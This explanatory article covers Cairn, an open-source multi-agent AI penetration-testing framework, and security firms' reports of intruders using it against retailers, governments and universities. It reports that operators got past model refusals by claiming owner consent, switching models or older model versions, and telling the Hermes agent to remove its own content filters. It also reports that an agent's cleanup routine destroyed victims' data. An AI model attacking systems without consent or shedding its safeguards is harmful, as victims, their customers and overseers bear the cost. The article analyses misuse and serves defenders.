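# Cairn, the open-source AI penetration-testing framework used in real attacks

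## What Cairn is and why it is in the news

Cairn is an open-source program that coordinates AI agents as they work from a starting point towards a goal. For example, a user might give it the address of a computer system and ask for a way in. The agents then search step by step and share what they learn. The developer describes Cairn as a general problem-solving engine, suited to mathematical proof among other problems. It first proved itself in penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before an attacker does. Since September 2026, several security companies have reported that intruders also use Cairn against shops, payment firms, governments, universities and other organisations without their permission.

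### Publisher, licence and following

An account called oritera publishes Cairn on GitHub. The project's README, titled *Cairn*, links to the X account le1xia0. DEV.co's *Cairn*, a profile of the project on a software company's site, says the repository was created in April 2026. The code was public by 23 April, the date of Gen Agent Trust Hub's *cairn-ai-pentest* (2026), a security audit of an AI-agent add-on whose instructions send users to oritera's repository. The latest release DEV.co lists is version 0.2.1, from 10 May.

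GitHub users can "star" a project to bookmark it or "fork" it to make a copy they can change. DEV.co lists about 1,900 stars and 269 forks for Cairn and gives 30 June 2026 as the date of the last update. An earlier snapshot, SourcePulse's *Cairn by oritera*, lists 1,212 stars when the repository was about a month old. So Cairn had a sizeable following well before anyone reported a crime committed with it. Stars indicate interest in the program but don't show who runs it or for what purpose.

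Anyone may download Cairn's code under the GNU Affero General Public License, version 3 (AGPLv3). This licence lets people use and change a program if they share the source code, including their changes, with those who receive it or use their version over a network. oritera's *Cairn*, the project's GitHub page, describes this as a licence for personal and educational use and offers a separate commercial licence to companies that want to avoid the duty to share, although the AGPLv3 itself does not forbid commercial use. In practice, neither licence does much to restrain intruders, who can copy and alter the code and ignore the terms. Mirko Zorz (2026), in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*, describes attackers who ran a customised copy with attack skills that the public version lacks.

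### Agents, harnesses and permission

A language model by itself only produces text. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, uses tools and chooses its next action based on what it has found. For example, it might read a web page, find signs that the site runs an out-of-date program, look up that program's known faults and choose which to check first. The software that gives the model tools, memory and tasks is called a harness.

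Cairn is a harness and contains no language model, so the operator (the person or group running it) connects it to one. According to DEV.co, the operator must also add security tools such as network scanners, because the core engine includes none. Each task is called a project and has one starting point and one goal. The agents post confirmed findings to a shared record called the blackboard, and the operator follows their progress on a web page called the control panel.

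Because the harness and the model are separate, an operator can swap one model for another. The README lists three supported back ends, the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi. The attackers in Mirko Zorz's account used models from two Chinese companies, Zhipu and DeepSeek. If one model refuses to attack a stranger's server, the operator can look for another that will.

Companies routinely hire penetration testers, agree with them which systems they may touch, and get back a list of weaknesses to repair. Red teams, groups that play the part of a real adversary, do similar work on a larger scale. Help Net Security's *BlacksmithAI* describes another open-source framework for this work, which uses separate agents for steps an intruder also needs: gathering information, scanning for services, evaluating weaknesses, exploiting them and examining how far the resulting access reaches.

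The difference between an authorised test and an attack is the owner's consent, which an agent cannot detect by examining the target system. DEV.co notes that Cairn does not check whether a target is legitimate. Such a check would be hard to build because an operator can simply claim that the owner has agreed, as the attackers in the case above did to their models. Authorised testers do use Cairn. In *Inside Cairn*, written for the security company NorForge, Snorre (2026) searched the internet for open control panels and found a considerable number of apparently legitimate red-team operations and more than 20 panels that were probably malicious.

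### The public reports

The reports of misuse fall within about ten weeks. Greig (2026) covers several of them in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*.

- 22 September 2026: Gambit Security described a financially motivated group that used Cairn to break into online retailers.
- 18 to 19 October: VULONE published its report on Cairn.
- 19 October: NorForge published its survey of open control panels.
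- 12 November: Palo Alto Networks released Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), the work of its threat-research team.
- 17 November: Google reported that it had seen Cairn in intrusions at companies in the US aerospace sector.
- 20 November: Amazon reported attacks on universities in East Asia in which Cairn's agents found an apparently unknown flaw.
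- 30 November: SOCRadar published its report on Cairn.
- 3 December: The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) relayed the AI company Perplexity's account of a failed attack that ran on Cairn.

Gambit recovered a server belonging to the attackers and found three harnesses in use: Hermes, Strix and Cairn. That finding prompted NorForge to look for more. Most of the panels it found required a login, but Snorre calls Cairn one of the most neglected platforms in this respect, and Amazon's investigation also began with a Cairn server that anyone on the internet could read. Cairn is therefore prominent partly because its operators are careless. Researchers can learn much less about intruders who lock their control panels, so the number of reports is a poor guide to how much Cairn is used compared with rival tools.

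The Perplexity case is the most recent. The company says the agent probed its systems for two weeks in late October and early November, using more than 40 disposable accounts and about 290 proxies, which are intermediary machines that hide where a request comes from. At one point it sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. Perplexity says the agent reached no internal services, private customer data or platform secrets, but the company is assessing its own defence, so this claim calls for some caution. According to The Hacker News, the agent was looking for Amazon cloud credentials that would let the attacker run two of the newest AI models. An exposed server held more than 10,000 files from the campaign, including workspaces aimed at two other, unnamed companies. Related attacks on those companies reportedly did obtain cloud credentials.

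Counts of the reports and victims vary. On 23 November, Zeljka Zorz (2026) called Amazon the fourth security company in about two months to document Cairn's use in attacks, in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*. The other three were most likely Gambit, NorForge and Unit 42, but this is an inference, and VULONE and Google had also published by then. Arghire (2026) put the number of victims at over 100 in the headline of *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* and at "hundreds" in the article's summary line, and counted at least three groups of attackers. Such totals can easily include organisations that intruders targeted but did not enter.

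Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the network-equipment company Cisco, has an unrelated framework called CAIRN for hunting malware that incorporates AI. Help Net Security wrote about it on 22 September, the same day as Gambit's report on the other Cairn. Capitalization doesn't reliably distinguish the two, because The Hacker News writes "CAIRN" in its Perplexity story but links to oritera's repository.

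### Why a familiar kind of attack made news

Cairn belongs to a group of programs that government agencies now call agentic offensive frameworks. In *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, Zeljka Zorz (2026) lists ARTEX, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI as other examples. On 30 November the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to numerous incidents involving such frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. It did not say what share of those incidents involved Cairn.

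Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that none of the weaknesses in recent incidents was novel, and that the agents used common tools a typical attacker could already get. The NCSC found that attackers could now work faster, more persistently and more cheaply. Amazon's university case appears to be an exception, because the agents there exploited a flaw that nobody had publicly recorded. This one case does not overturn the NCSC's description of the incidents it has seen, but it suggests that agents are not limited to known flaws.

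Eyal Sela, the researcher behind Gambit's study, considers Cairn more significant than ARTEX because of its design. Sela told Greig that Cairn has no internal structure specific to cybersecurity, and that a more generic tool is less predictable in how it solves a task. Based on the record of attacks so far, though, ARTEX deserves at least as much attention, because Greig connects it with attacks on South Korean and Japanese financial institutions and the FBI issued an advisory about it in November.

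### Zero-days, attribution and confidence

A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maintainers do not know about and that has no fix when someone first exploits it. The term gets attention in headlines because defenders have no fix to install. Zero-days are difficult to prove because an investigator has to show that the flaw was not already known. Amazon searched for any fix, advisory or earlier mention of the flaw in the university case and found none, so it concluded with high confidence that the flaw was a zero-day.

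"High confidence" is one of the levels, usually low, medium (or moderate) and high, that analysts attach to a judgement to show how certain they are of it. The level applies only to that judgement, not to the whole report. Bot Mutiny's *Amazon* (2026) records high confidence for the zero-day but only moderate confidence for the conclusion, from the same investigation, that a "Chinese-nexus" actor was responsible. Companies do not share a common scale, so one firm's "moderate" may not equal another's.

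Security companies use the label China-nexus, or Chinese-nexus, for activity they link to China. The label alone does not mean that the Chinese state directed the activity. In Amazon's case, the clues included prompts in Simplified Chinese and timestamps in China Standard Time, which are better evidence of the operators' language and location than of who they work for. Unit 42 also addressed purpose, assessing with moderate confidence that the activity it saw was China-nexus intelligence collection. NorForge's busiest group of panels also used Chinese, but Snorre saw signs of a financial motive and no obvious state-sponsored activity. News headlines tend to omit these distinctions. Greig's uses "Chinese hackers", although Amazon assessed only a China nexus, and with moderate confidence.

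## What the developer published: the design and a competition result

Cairn's developer briefly describes how the program works in the project's README, *Cairn*, and reports one supporting result, from a contest for AI hacking agents. Tencent Cloud, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, held the contest in April 2026. Investigators who later opened attackers' control panels needed to understand Cairn's design to interpret what they found.

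### A search with a known start and an unknown path

A penetration tester knows which system to examine (the origin) and what counts as success (the goal), but has to discover the steps in between. Computer scientists call this kind of problem a state-space search. A state is the situation at one moment, and each action leads to another state. In a maze, the state is the walker's position, the actions are the turns, and a solution is a sequence of turns that ends at the exit.

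The number of possible sequences grows very quickly with their length. A searcher with ten options at each step has a million possible six-step sequences, and a real computer system usually offers far more than ten options. The developer calls the search space near-infinite. Since nobody can try every sequence, a searcher needs good judgement about what to try next, which the language model supplies, and a reliable record of what it has learned, which Cairn keeps.

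Cairn stores each project as a graph, a set of points joined by lines, which grows from the origin towards the goal. The graph holds three kinds of record. A fact is a confirmed finding. An intent is a direction that no agent has explored yet. A hint is advice that a human can add at any time, and agents take it in when they next read the graph. Snorre found the same structure on open control panels, where each project had its own blackboard and moved through cycles of intents and facts. The panel shows the operator the graph, including branches that never reach the goal.

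Nothing in this scheme is specific to computers. The developer considers Cairn suitable for any problem with a clear start and a clear test of success, including vulnerability research. Writing a good novel would not qualify, because nobody could say exactly when the agents had finished. The README gives a result only for penetration testing, so the wider claim is plausible but has little evidence yet.

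### How a project advances

A project moves forward through three types of task, called bootstrap, reason and explore. Cairn starts AI agents as workers to do these tasks, and the same kind of worker can do any of them.

In Bootstrap, the first step, a worker tries to solve the whole problem directly and records what it finds as a fact. If it reaches the goal, the project ends, so an easy problem never needs a large graph.

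In a reason task, a worker reads the entire graph, checks whether the project has met its goal and, if not, decides what to explore next. It can declare the project complete, add new intents, or add nothing if the open intents already cover the promising directions.

In an explore task, a worker claims one intent, follows it and reports a single fact. Claiming the intent keeps two workers from doing the same job. Reporting only one fact keeps the graph short, which probably helps because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a full log of every action would soon reach that limit. But the other workers never see any detail that the first one left out of its fact.

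Reason and explore tasks alternate until a worker declares the project complete. The developer defines a fact as confirmed and objective, but the README describes no step in which a second worker checks it. A worker that misreads a result can therefore put an error on the blackboard that later workers may build on. Because completion is also a worker's judgement, a project marked complete on an attacker's control panel is evidence of a break-in, but an investigator still has to confirm it from other traces.

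### Server, dispatcher and workers

Cairn has three main components. The server stores the facts, intents and hints, and keeps the graph consistent. The dispatcher reads the graph, schedules tasks, starts and stops the workers, and writes their results back. Each worker receives a prompt and returns a structured answer, but cannot change the graph directly.

Several workers can run on one project at the same time. Each project normally has its own container, an isolated software environment with its own files and programs, which its workers share. Because only the dispatcher writes results, two workers that finish at the same moment should not overwrite each other's findings. If a worker crashes, another can continue from the graph. A June 2026 copy of the README describes only containers, but a newer version makes this isolation optional by adding a mode in which the agents run directly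 on the operator's computer with the user's own permissions.

The main difference between Cairn and many similar systems is that its workers have no fixed roles. The next task depends on the state of the graph, and any free worker can take it. WgpSec's *tchkiller*, built for the same Tencent contest, has separate agents for reconnaissance, analysis and exploitation, and another that judges whether the work is finished. Tencent (2026) describes its own system, Xuanwu Atuin AI, in which a manager directs specialised agents and tracks failed hypotheses.

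Fixed roles let a developer write detailed instructions for each job, use a cheaper model for the simple ones and predict roughly what the system will do, but Cairn's team sees them as a handicap. According to Tencent Cloud's *Tsec-Hackathon*, the contest's online guide to its entries, the team believes that predefined roles project human limitations onto machines. The reasoning seems to be that people specialise because no one can learn everything, while a single language model already has some knowledge of every part of the job.

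### A worked example

A number puzzle shows how the records build up. In the sum SEND + MORE = MONEY, each letter stands for a different digit and no number begins with zero. The origin is the sum, and the goal is to find the digit for every letter. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 1,814,400 ways to give the eight letters different digits before applying the other rules.

A current language model would probably solve this puzzle in the bootstrap task, but in the invented run below, the first worker makes only a little progress. The last column shows how many assignments remain possible given the facts on the board.

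| Step | Task | Record added | Assignments left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bootstrap | Fact: M is 1, because two four-digit numbers add up to less than 20,000 | 181,440 |
| 2 | Reason | Intent: work out D and E from the right-hand column | 181,440 |
| 3 | Explore | Fact: the right-hand column alone fixes neither D nor E | 181,440 |
| 4 | (Human) | Hint: start from the left | 181,440 |
| 5 | Reason | Intent: work out S and O from the thousands column | 181,440 |
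| 6 | Explore | Fact: O is 0, and S is 8 or 9 | 5,040 |
| 7 | Reason | Two intents: test S = 8 and test S = 9 | 5,040 |
| 8 | Explore | Fact: S cannot be 8 | 2,520 |
| 9 | Explore | Fact: if S is 9, then R is 8 and N is one more than E | 60 |
| 10 | Reason | Intent: find D, E and Y from what remains | 60 |
| 11 | Explore | Fact: D is 7, E is 5, N is 6 and Y is 2 | 1 |
| 12 | Reason | Complete: 9567 + 1085 = 10652 | 1 |

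The hint at step 4 only shows the agents where to look, without giving any digits, but the next reason task then produces an intent about the thousands column instead of another attempt on the right-hand one. In the thousands column, S plus 1 plus a possible carry must be at least 10, because the answer has five digits. So S is 8 or 9, and O is 0 because M is already 1.

Step 8 is a dead end. If S were 8, the hundreds column would have to produce a carry, which would require E to be 9 and N to be 0, but O is already 0. The README does not describe a special record for dead ends. Since every explore task returns a fact, the obvious way to record this dead end is as a fact about what does not work. That fact halves the number of assignments left and lets every later worker avoid trying S = 8 again.

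Two workers could do steps 8 and 9 at the same time, because neither step needs the other's result. Most of the puzzle can't be split this way. Step 11, for example, can't usefully begin until the earlier facts are on the board, however many workers are free. A break-in that depends on a chain of discoveries has the same limit, so extra agents help most when there are many separate leads to check.

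### The older ideas behind the design

The developer names three older ideas in the README: the blackboard architecture, stigmergy and the observe-orient-decide-act loop.

The blackboard architecture dates from artificial intelligence research in the 1970s. Corkill's *Blackboard Systems* compares it to a group of specialists who solve a problem together by writing on a shared blackboard. In software, the specialists are separate program modules called knowledge sources. Corkill describes their control as "opportunistic" because the system can take the most appropriate action at each step rather than having to follow a fixed order. Cairn's reason task handles this control by reading the whole graph and choosing what to explore next.

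The specialists must also be able to understand each other's writing. Corkill compares private jargon on the board to a meeting where everyone speaks a different language. A specialised notation can express more, but fewer modules can read it, so designers of older systems had to compromise. Language models reduce this problem because they can all read ordinary prose. Unlike a traditional blackboard system, which combines modules with different expertise, Cairn uses interchangeable workers.

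Stigmergy is coordination through changes to a shared environment. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word in 1959 to explain how termites build complex nests without a leader or a plan. The work they have already done prompts what they do next. Ants do something similar when they follow and strengthen scent trails. In Cairn, agents never contact each other, but each fact an agent posts changes what the others do next. The name fits because a cairn is a pile of stones that marks a path for later walkers.

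This arrangement also scales easily, because each new agent only needs access to the shared blackboard. If agents sent messages directly to one another, ten agents would form 45 pairs and twenty would form 190. Tencent Cloud lists an "ant colony algorithm" among the features of the team's entry. In computer science, this term usually means a method in which simulated ants leave numerical trails that fade over time and attract other ants according to their strength. The README mentions no such numbers, so the comparison with ants is probably loose.

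John Boyd, a US Air Force officer, developed the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop from his study of air combat. A pilot observes the situation, interprets it, chooses a response and acts, then starts again. Boyd thought the side that went through the loop faster would gain an advantage. In Cairn, observing means reading the full graph, orienting means assessing the current state, deciding means choosing intents and acting means exploring one. The loop can be split between agents, because one worker can post an intent and another can follow it.

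None of these ideas is new, and Cairn's design is simple for its field. Earlier blackboard systems needed experts to write each module's knowledge by hand. Cairn can skip this step because its language model already contains a lot of relevant knowledge.

### Coordination from Cairn, ability from the model

The coding agents that Cairn supports (Claude Code, Codex and Pi) let a language model read and write files and run commands. In the puzzle above, Cairn would have stored the facts and scheduled the tasks, but the model would have done all the arithmetic. In a penetration test, the model likewise has to recognise a weakness, work out how to test it and interpret the response.

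Good coordination can still make a large difference. Tencent tested its Xuanwu Atuin system on CyberGym, a benchmark in which agents have to construct inputs that trigger known software flaws. The same model scored 84.0% in Tencent's system and 68.7% in Claude Code. That gap of about 15 percentage points is large enough to take seriously, although Tencent was testing its own product and Atuin's design differs from Cairn's.

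Other results suggest that the benefit depends on the model. *CTFusion* (2026) entered agents in live hacking contests during 2025, pairing each of several models with two harnesses, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. At CubeCTF, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came 90th with D-CIPHER and did not place with EnIGMA, while GPT-4.1 came 163rd with EnIGMA and 180th with D-CIPHER. At UIUCTF later that month, GPT-4.1 came 335th with EnIGMA and 535th with D-CIPHER. Neither harness was better in every case, though these models are now old and a few contests make a small sample.

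The README doesn't compare a model's results on the same problems with and without Cairn, so it doesn't show how much Cairn itself contributed to the Tencent contest result. That result came from the combination of Cairn, a coding agent and a model, which the README doesn't name. An operator who connects a stronger or weaker model should expect different results.

### The Tencent contest

Tencent Cloud's Intelligent Penetration Challenge is a contest between AI agents. The first edition, in November 2025, drew 238 teams with 518 participants, according to Xi'an Jiaotong University's *XJTU team claims second place globally in AI cybersecurity hackathon* (2025). Teams had to build agents that could carry out the whole penetration test automatically, and Tencent Cloud says it strictly restricts manual penetration work by contestants. Cairn competed in the second edition, in April 2026.

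The contest resembles a "capture the flag" competition, in which the organisers build deliberately vulnerable systems and hide a secret piece of text, the flag, in each one. Competitors submit the text to prove that they got in. WgpSec designed its tool for a contest with several zones that unlock over time, points and one or more flags for each problem, and at most three target systems running at once. The zones cover web applications, publicly known flaws and cloud services, networks with several layers, and the systems that manage accounts in a company's Windows network. This is one entrant's understanding of the format and may not match the official rules in every detail.

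Cairn's developer reports that 610 teams and 1,345 participants entered the competition's second edition, and that Cairn finished third and was the only entry to solve all 54 problems. The organiser's guide supports some of these claims.

| Claim | Developer's README | Organiser's guide |
|---|---|---|
| Final ranking | Third | Third |
| Problems solved | All 54, the only team to do so | The only team to solve everything |
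| Size of the second edition | 610 teams, 1,345 participants | More than 800 teams over both editions |
| Cost of the entry | No figure | 7,692 yuan |
| Testing before the contest | None | No statement |

The guide lists the team as Bytex and links its entry to Cairn. It describes itself as the contest's official repository, although it is hosted under the GitHub account Yeti-791 and not under Tencent's name. The team counts also match, since 238 and 610 add up to 848. The claims of third place and a full solve are therefore fairly well supported. Both were in the June copy of the README, months before the first public report of a crime committed with Cairn.

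The cost was 7,692 yuan (roughly 1,100 US dollars), or about 142 yuan per problem. The guide does not explain what this figure includes. The team may have supplied it, since the same column also contains the teams' own design philosophies. If it covers all model use, solving every problem cost less than a fifth of the 40,000 yuan that the organiser offered for second or third place.

According to the README, nobody had tested the system before the competition, and the full pipeline first ran at 4 a.m. on race day. The developer is the only source for this. It is possible, since contestants often finish their software at the last minute, but it also makes a good result look more impressive. WgpSec scheduled its own tool to run from 13 to 17 April, so the contest probably lasted several days. If so, Bytex may have had time to fix problems after the first day. The organiser has published a link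 to the teams' full conversations with their models, which could show how the agents worked during the contest but not what the team did beforehand.

The developer also writes that the entry used no training, no tuning and no tools specific to the field. This refers to what the team added to Cairn. The model's maker had already trained it on a great deal of text, almost certainly including material on computer security, and a coding agent can run ordinary programs without a special connection to them. The contest checklist for another entry, WgpSec's, requires at least 534 entries in a database of known flaws and at least 78 written guides to methods. Cairn's team solved every problem without such a library, which suggests that strong models may need less of this help than many developers assumed.

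### Why a full solve came third

Two teams finished ahead of a team that had solved every problem, so the ranking must have depended on more than a fixed number of points for each problem. Neither the README nor the organiser's guide gives the scoring rule.

Speed is one possible explanation. Many hacking contests award more points to teams that solve a problem first, so a team that solved 50 problems quickly could overtake one that solved 54 slowly. Penalties for wrong answers or for using official hints could also put a team with fewer solved problems ahead.

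The judges may also have marked the teams' presentations. The organiser's guide contains the prize-winning teams' slides, which it calls *dabian*, a Chinese word used for defending a thesis before a panel. This suggests the teams had to answer questions about their work, but the guide does not say whether the panel's opinion affected the ranking.

Other contests have used both kinds of rule. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes the AI contest at CSAW, a student cybersecurity event, where the 2025 score was 30% problems solved, 50% creativity and 20% presentation. A team could solve every problem and still lose to a more original entry. In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US military's research agency DARPA, the organisers multiplied each team's total by a factor based on the accuracy of its submissions, according to *SoK* (2026). These examples show how a team can solve every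 problem and finish third, but they are not evidence of what Tencent did.

The ranking is weak evidence of whether Cairn's design is better than its rivals'. The winning entry, BreachWeave, assigned fixed roles to a manager, solvers and an observer, and had seven models compete for the work, but a system without predefined roles solved the most problems. Without the scoring rule and a list of the models each team used, the result offers little support for or against predefined roles.

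### What the contest can show about real networks

Every contest problem is built to have a solution, so an agent is right to keep searching. A well-maintained network may contain no way in that the agent can find, and continuing to search then only wastes time and money. The goal is also clearer in a contest, because the organiser's system accepts or rejects each flag, which corrects false reports of success. An intruder's agent often has no such check.

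Staff at a real organisation can also notice an attack partway through and block the connection, change passwords or repair the flaw. A capture-the-flag contest usually has no defenders, so the agents don't need to avoid detection. Solving all 54 problems is therefore weak evidence about how often Cairn would get past an alert security team.

Memorisation is another difficulty with tests of this sort, because a model that has read the published solution to a problem can repeat it without working anything out. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) cites a comparison in *CTFusion* between live contests and an older benchmark, in which removing 71 cases of memorisation lowered the agents' average success rate by 29 percentage points. A live contest with new problems largely avoids this, although the Tencent contest apparently had a zone for publicly known flaws, where memorisation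 would help.

That kind of memory would also help a real intruder, because many organisations run software with known, unpatched flaws. This fits the NCSC's assessment of recent incidents. An agent that can recognise and exploit an old flaw is dangerous even if it never discovers a new one. In this respect, the contest may be closer to real attacks than it first appears.

There is better evidence that agents can handle unfamiliar systems. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) entered an agent called PentestGPT v2 in a season of Hack The Box, an online hacking platform, from May to August 2025. The platform released 13 new machines during the season, and no solutions were public until it ended. Running on Claude Opus 4.1, the agent broke into 10 machines and finished in the top 100 of 8,036 active participants. It succeeded on all eight easy and medium machines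 and two of the three hard ones, but on neither of the two in the most difficult category. In all three failures, it ran out of paths to explore without finding the solution. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these failures are a poor guide to the limits of today's agents.

Cairn's result fits this pattern and is also some evidence of its reliability. In DARPA's contest, which ran for almost 143 hours, three teams had severe stability problems, and *SoK* attributes most of the gap in scores to stability. Cairn must have been reasonably reliable to work through 54 problems, and if the developer's account of the 4 a.m. start is true, it became so very quickly. That reliability matters to an intruder who wants to run hundreds of projects with little supervision.

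The organiser warns that the contest results show only what the entries could do at the time. Since then, operators have been able to connect Cairn to newer models, and some have changed the program itself. The attackers in Unit 42's case did this, so their victims faced a different system from the one that came third in April.

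## Attackers' servers recovered by researchers: shops, governments and payment firms

Gambit Security, VULONE and SOCRadar each obtained files from a server that an intruder had used to run AI agents. A victim normally sees only the traffic that reaches its own systems, but the intruder's server may also hold the list of targets, the instructions to the agents, their logs and the stolen data. Cairn's blackboard is an especially detailed record.

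But agents wrote much of this material themselves, and they can misread their results, so a file of stolen customer records is better evidence than an agent's report that it reached a customer database. The three companies also sell security services, which gives them a reason to present a threat as serious.

### Online shops and their customers' cards

*Autonomous AI Agents are breaking into hundreds of Online Retailers* (Sela, 2026) describes a financially motivated operator whose campaign goes back to July 2026 and was still running when Gambit published what it calls an interim report on 22 September. Gambit reconstructed the campaign from the operator's staging server, a machine where an intruder keeps tools and stolen files.

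The operator gave each of the three harnesses a different job.

| Harness | Job in the campaign | Model | Activity on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strix | Searching for weaknesses | GLM 5.2, later DeepSeek v4 Pro | 146 runs against 138 hosts, 23 to 31 August |
| Cairn | Breaking in and pursuing a set objective | DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 105 projects, 10 to 15 September |
| Hermes | Launching jobs, steering them and guiding the later stages | Claude Opus 4.6 | 260 sessions with 1,951 typed prompts |

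Strix is an open-source penetration-testing tool. Its runs averaged a little over four hours, with about three in progress at any time, and some of its reports became the starting point for Cairn. The operator's console was Hermes, a general-purpose open-source agent that remembers past sessions and can write new instructions for itself.

Constantin (2026), in *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan*, names Claude, DeepSeek and GLM as the models that ran the attacks. The campaign as a whole used all three, but the Cairn projects used a DeepSeek model. The operator ran Claude, made by the US company Anthropic, inside Hermes, and used an older version after newer models refused the requests. The operator also gave Hermes instructions for removing its own content filters.

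Each Cairn project received one or more target domains and an objective, such as administrator access. The agents worked for hours until they reached the objective, ran out of time or were stopped by the operator. When they got in, it usually took less than a day, and often only a few hours.

The agents chose each route as they went, so their methods mostly differed from one victim to the next, and defenders can't count on seeing the same sequence of actions each time. In one completed project, the agents started at a public login page, gained full control of the server behind it and went on to a second server. This took at least ten steps, most of which depended on something the agents had found earlier.

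Gambit counted at least 27 companies that were compromised to some degree between 10 and 15 September. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports this figure alongside more than 100 attacks, but the evidence is too incomplete to conclude that about one attack in four succeeded. Someone had deleted 57 of the 105 projects, so Gambit could examine the state of only 48. The surviving projects could overstate or understate Cairn's success, depending on whether the operator mostly deleted failures or finished jobs. A project can also have several target domains, and Hermes carried out some of the hacking directly.

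The most serious known loss is at least 600,000 unexpired card records from two companies. The operator also placed skimmers, scripts that copy card details as customers type them in, on the websites of five companies. A skimmer can keep collecting new cards until the shop removes it. The remaining victims include a large hospitality company, a major US airline, an industrial supplies distributor and an online fashion retailer. Gambit reports only "some level of access" for these, which could mean anything from a minor account to an important database.

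Gambit could check part of this directly, because the stolen data was on the server and researchers could look for the skimmers on the shops' public websites. Some of the scripts were still there, and others were gone but appeared in the records of services that scan websites. For the rest, Gambit relied on the agents' own reports, together with logs showing successful responses from a victim's server or lists of what the agents had reached.

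Sela defends this reliance by arguing that the agents' reports proved accurate where Gambit could compare them with other evidence. That is a reasonable argument, but the easiest cases to check were those in which an attack had left stolen data or a visible skimmer. Those are mostly successes, so checking them reveals little about how often an agent reports a success that never happened. Sela accepts that a few errors are possible and expects the true campaign to be larger than the report describes. Gambit's count may include a few false claims and still miss many victims from July and August.

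It is also unclear how much of the final damage Cairn did. Gambit describes it as the engine for the whole break-in, from first contact to the objective. But Hermes gave guidance once the agents were inside, and the operator asked Hermes about adding scripts to web pages and making them hard to notice. Most likely, Cairn often gained the initial access, and the operator used Hermes for at least some of the skimmers.

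### Data lost in a cleanup

Intruders often delete their temporary files and other traces before they leave, to leave less evidence. In this campaign, the operator had agents do some of this cleanup. Gambit found instructions in the operator's playbook that could disrupt a company's business by deleting data. According to the summary of Sela's report, an agent's cleanup routine destroyed the victim's data in one case. The main text says such disruption happened in "some of the breaches", so it may have affected more than one victim.

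The operator probably did not want this outcome. A skimmer earns money only while the shop keeps trading, and lost data is likely to make a company look for an intruder. More likely, the agent misjudged which files belonged to the attacker or applied a broad instruction too literally. A human can make the same mistake, but an agent that works through many companies with little supervision can repeat it at each one before anybody notices.

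There was some human supervision. The operator typed some messages about removing traces, and one message tells Hermes which files to leave alone. Sela's summary attributes the damage to "the agent" and does not tie it to Cairn in particular, so the damage is best understood as a danger of the whole setup.

An automated attack meant only to steal card details can still leave a company without the records it needs to run. The damage can resemble a ransomware attack in which there is nobody to pay. If the intruder kept no copy of the data, recovery depends on backups that the agents could not reach.

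### Governments and companies in Asia

VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* describes a platform that another operator built on Cairn. From 29 September to 15 October, anyone on the internet could open a directory of working files on the operator's server without a password. A security researcher on X noticed the directory and alerted VULONE.

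VULONE copied the 339 files in the directory and then entered the server itself, "under authorization" according to its report. It preserved 16.4 gigabytes of material, including the operation's data and the storage of the containers the agents had worked in. It also recorded a hash of the material, a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change but can't show that the agents' records were accurate.

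Other people had found the directory too. Its access log shows more than 753,000 requests from 19,307 internet addresses, many of them automated, and at least one other party was downloading the same databases while VULONE collected them. The files referred to victims' systems and contained working credentials, so the operator's carelessness exposed the victims again, to strangers who may have intended to use the data themselves.

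The data covers 66 active projects against named organisations, which ran from 24 September to 14 October. The introduction to the report speaks of "sixteen days", but those dates span three weeks. Sixteen days is roughly how long the directory was open. In 48 of the projects, the agents gained some access. (Gambit could also examine 48 projects, but that is a coincidence.)

| Highest access reached | Projects | What it allows |
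|---|---|---|
| Highest privilege | 6 | Full control of the machine |
| Ordinary command level | 39 | Running commands with limited rights |
| Earlier stage | 3 | Sending instructions through a page planted on the server |
| None of these | 18 | |

Each level describes a single machine, so the table is a poor guide to the harm done. Full control of a forgotten test server may matter less than limited access to a machine that holds citizens' records. Still, the table records access in almost three-quarters of the projects, which is a high proportion even if some entries turn out to be wrong.

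The government targets were in Vietnam, Taiwan, Indonesia and India and included bodies responsible for defence, public security, lawmaking, intelligence and advanced computing. The operator also targeted companies in payments, retail, travel, web hosting and business software. Some targets may have kept the agents out, since 18 of the projects reached none of the levels that VULONE counted.

Cairn had a more central role here than in Gambit's case, because the operator built the whole platform on it. The operator added scripts to keep Cairn running and others to search victims' systems for passwords. The platform used 116 worker containers. There were more containers than active projects, although Cairn normally gives each project only one. Some projects may have needed a replacement container, or the operator may have deleted other projects before the researchers found the platform.

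Cairn's dispatcher logged about 230,000 events over twelve days, or roughly 13 a minute. VULONE estimates that the platform used 36.7 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, or more than 550 million for each active project. Most of these tokens were probably read rather than written, because a worker has to reread the graph and the output of its tools repeatedly. The event and token counts measure the agents' activity and don't indicate how much they achieved.

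VULONE says this operation was larger than any it had previously seen attributed to a single operator. The retail campaign had more projects, with 105 in six days, but the counts may not be strictly comparable because this operation's 66 includes only active projects.

The access figures come from the operation's own data. Some folders hold the results of successful intrusions, and a saved response from a victim's machine is stronger evidence than an agent's one-line fact. Researchers can also compare several records of the same event in the task databases, logs and command history. But these records all come from the same platform, so an agent's mistake could appear in more than one of them. Confirmation from the target organisations would be stronger evidence.

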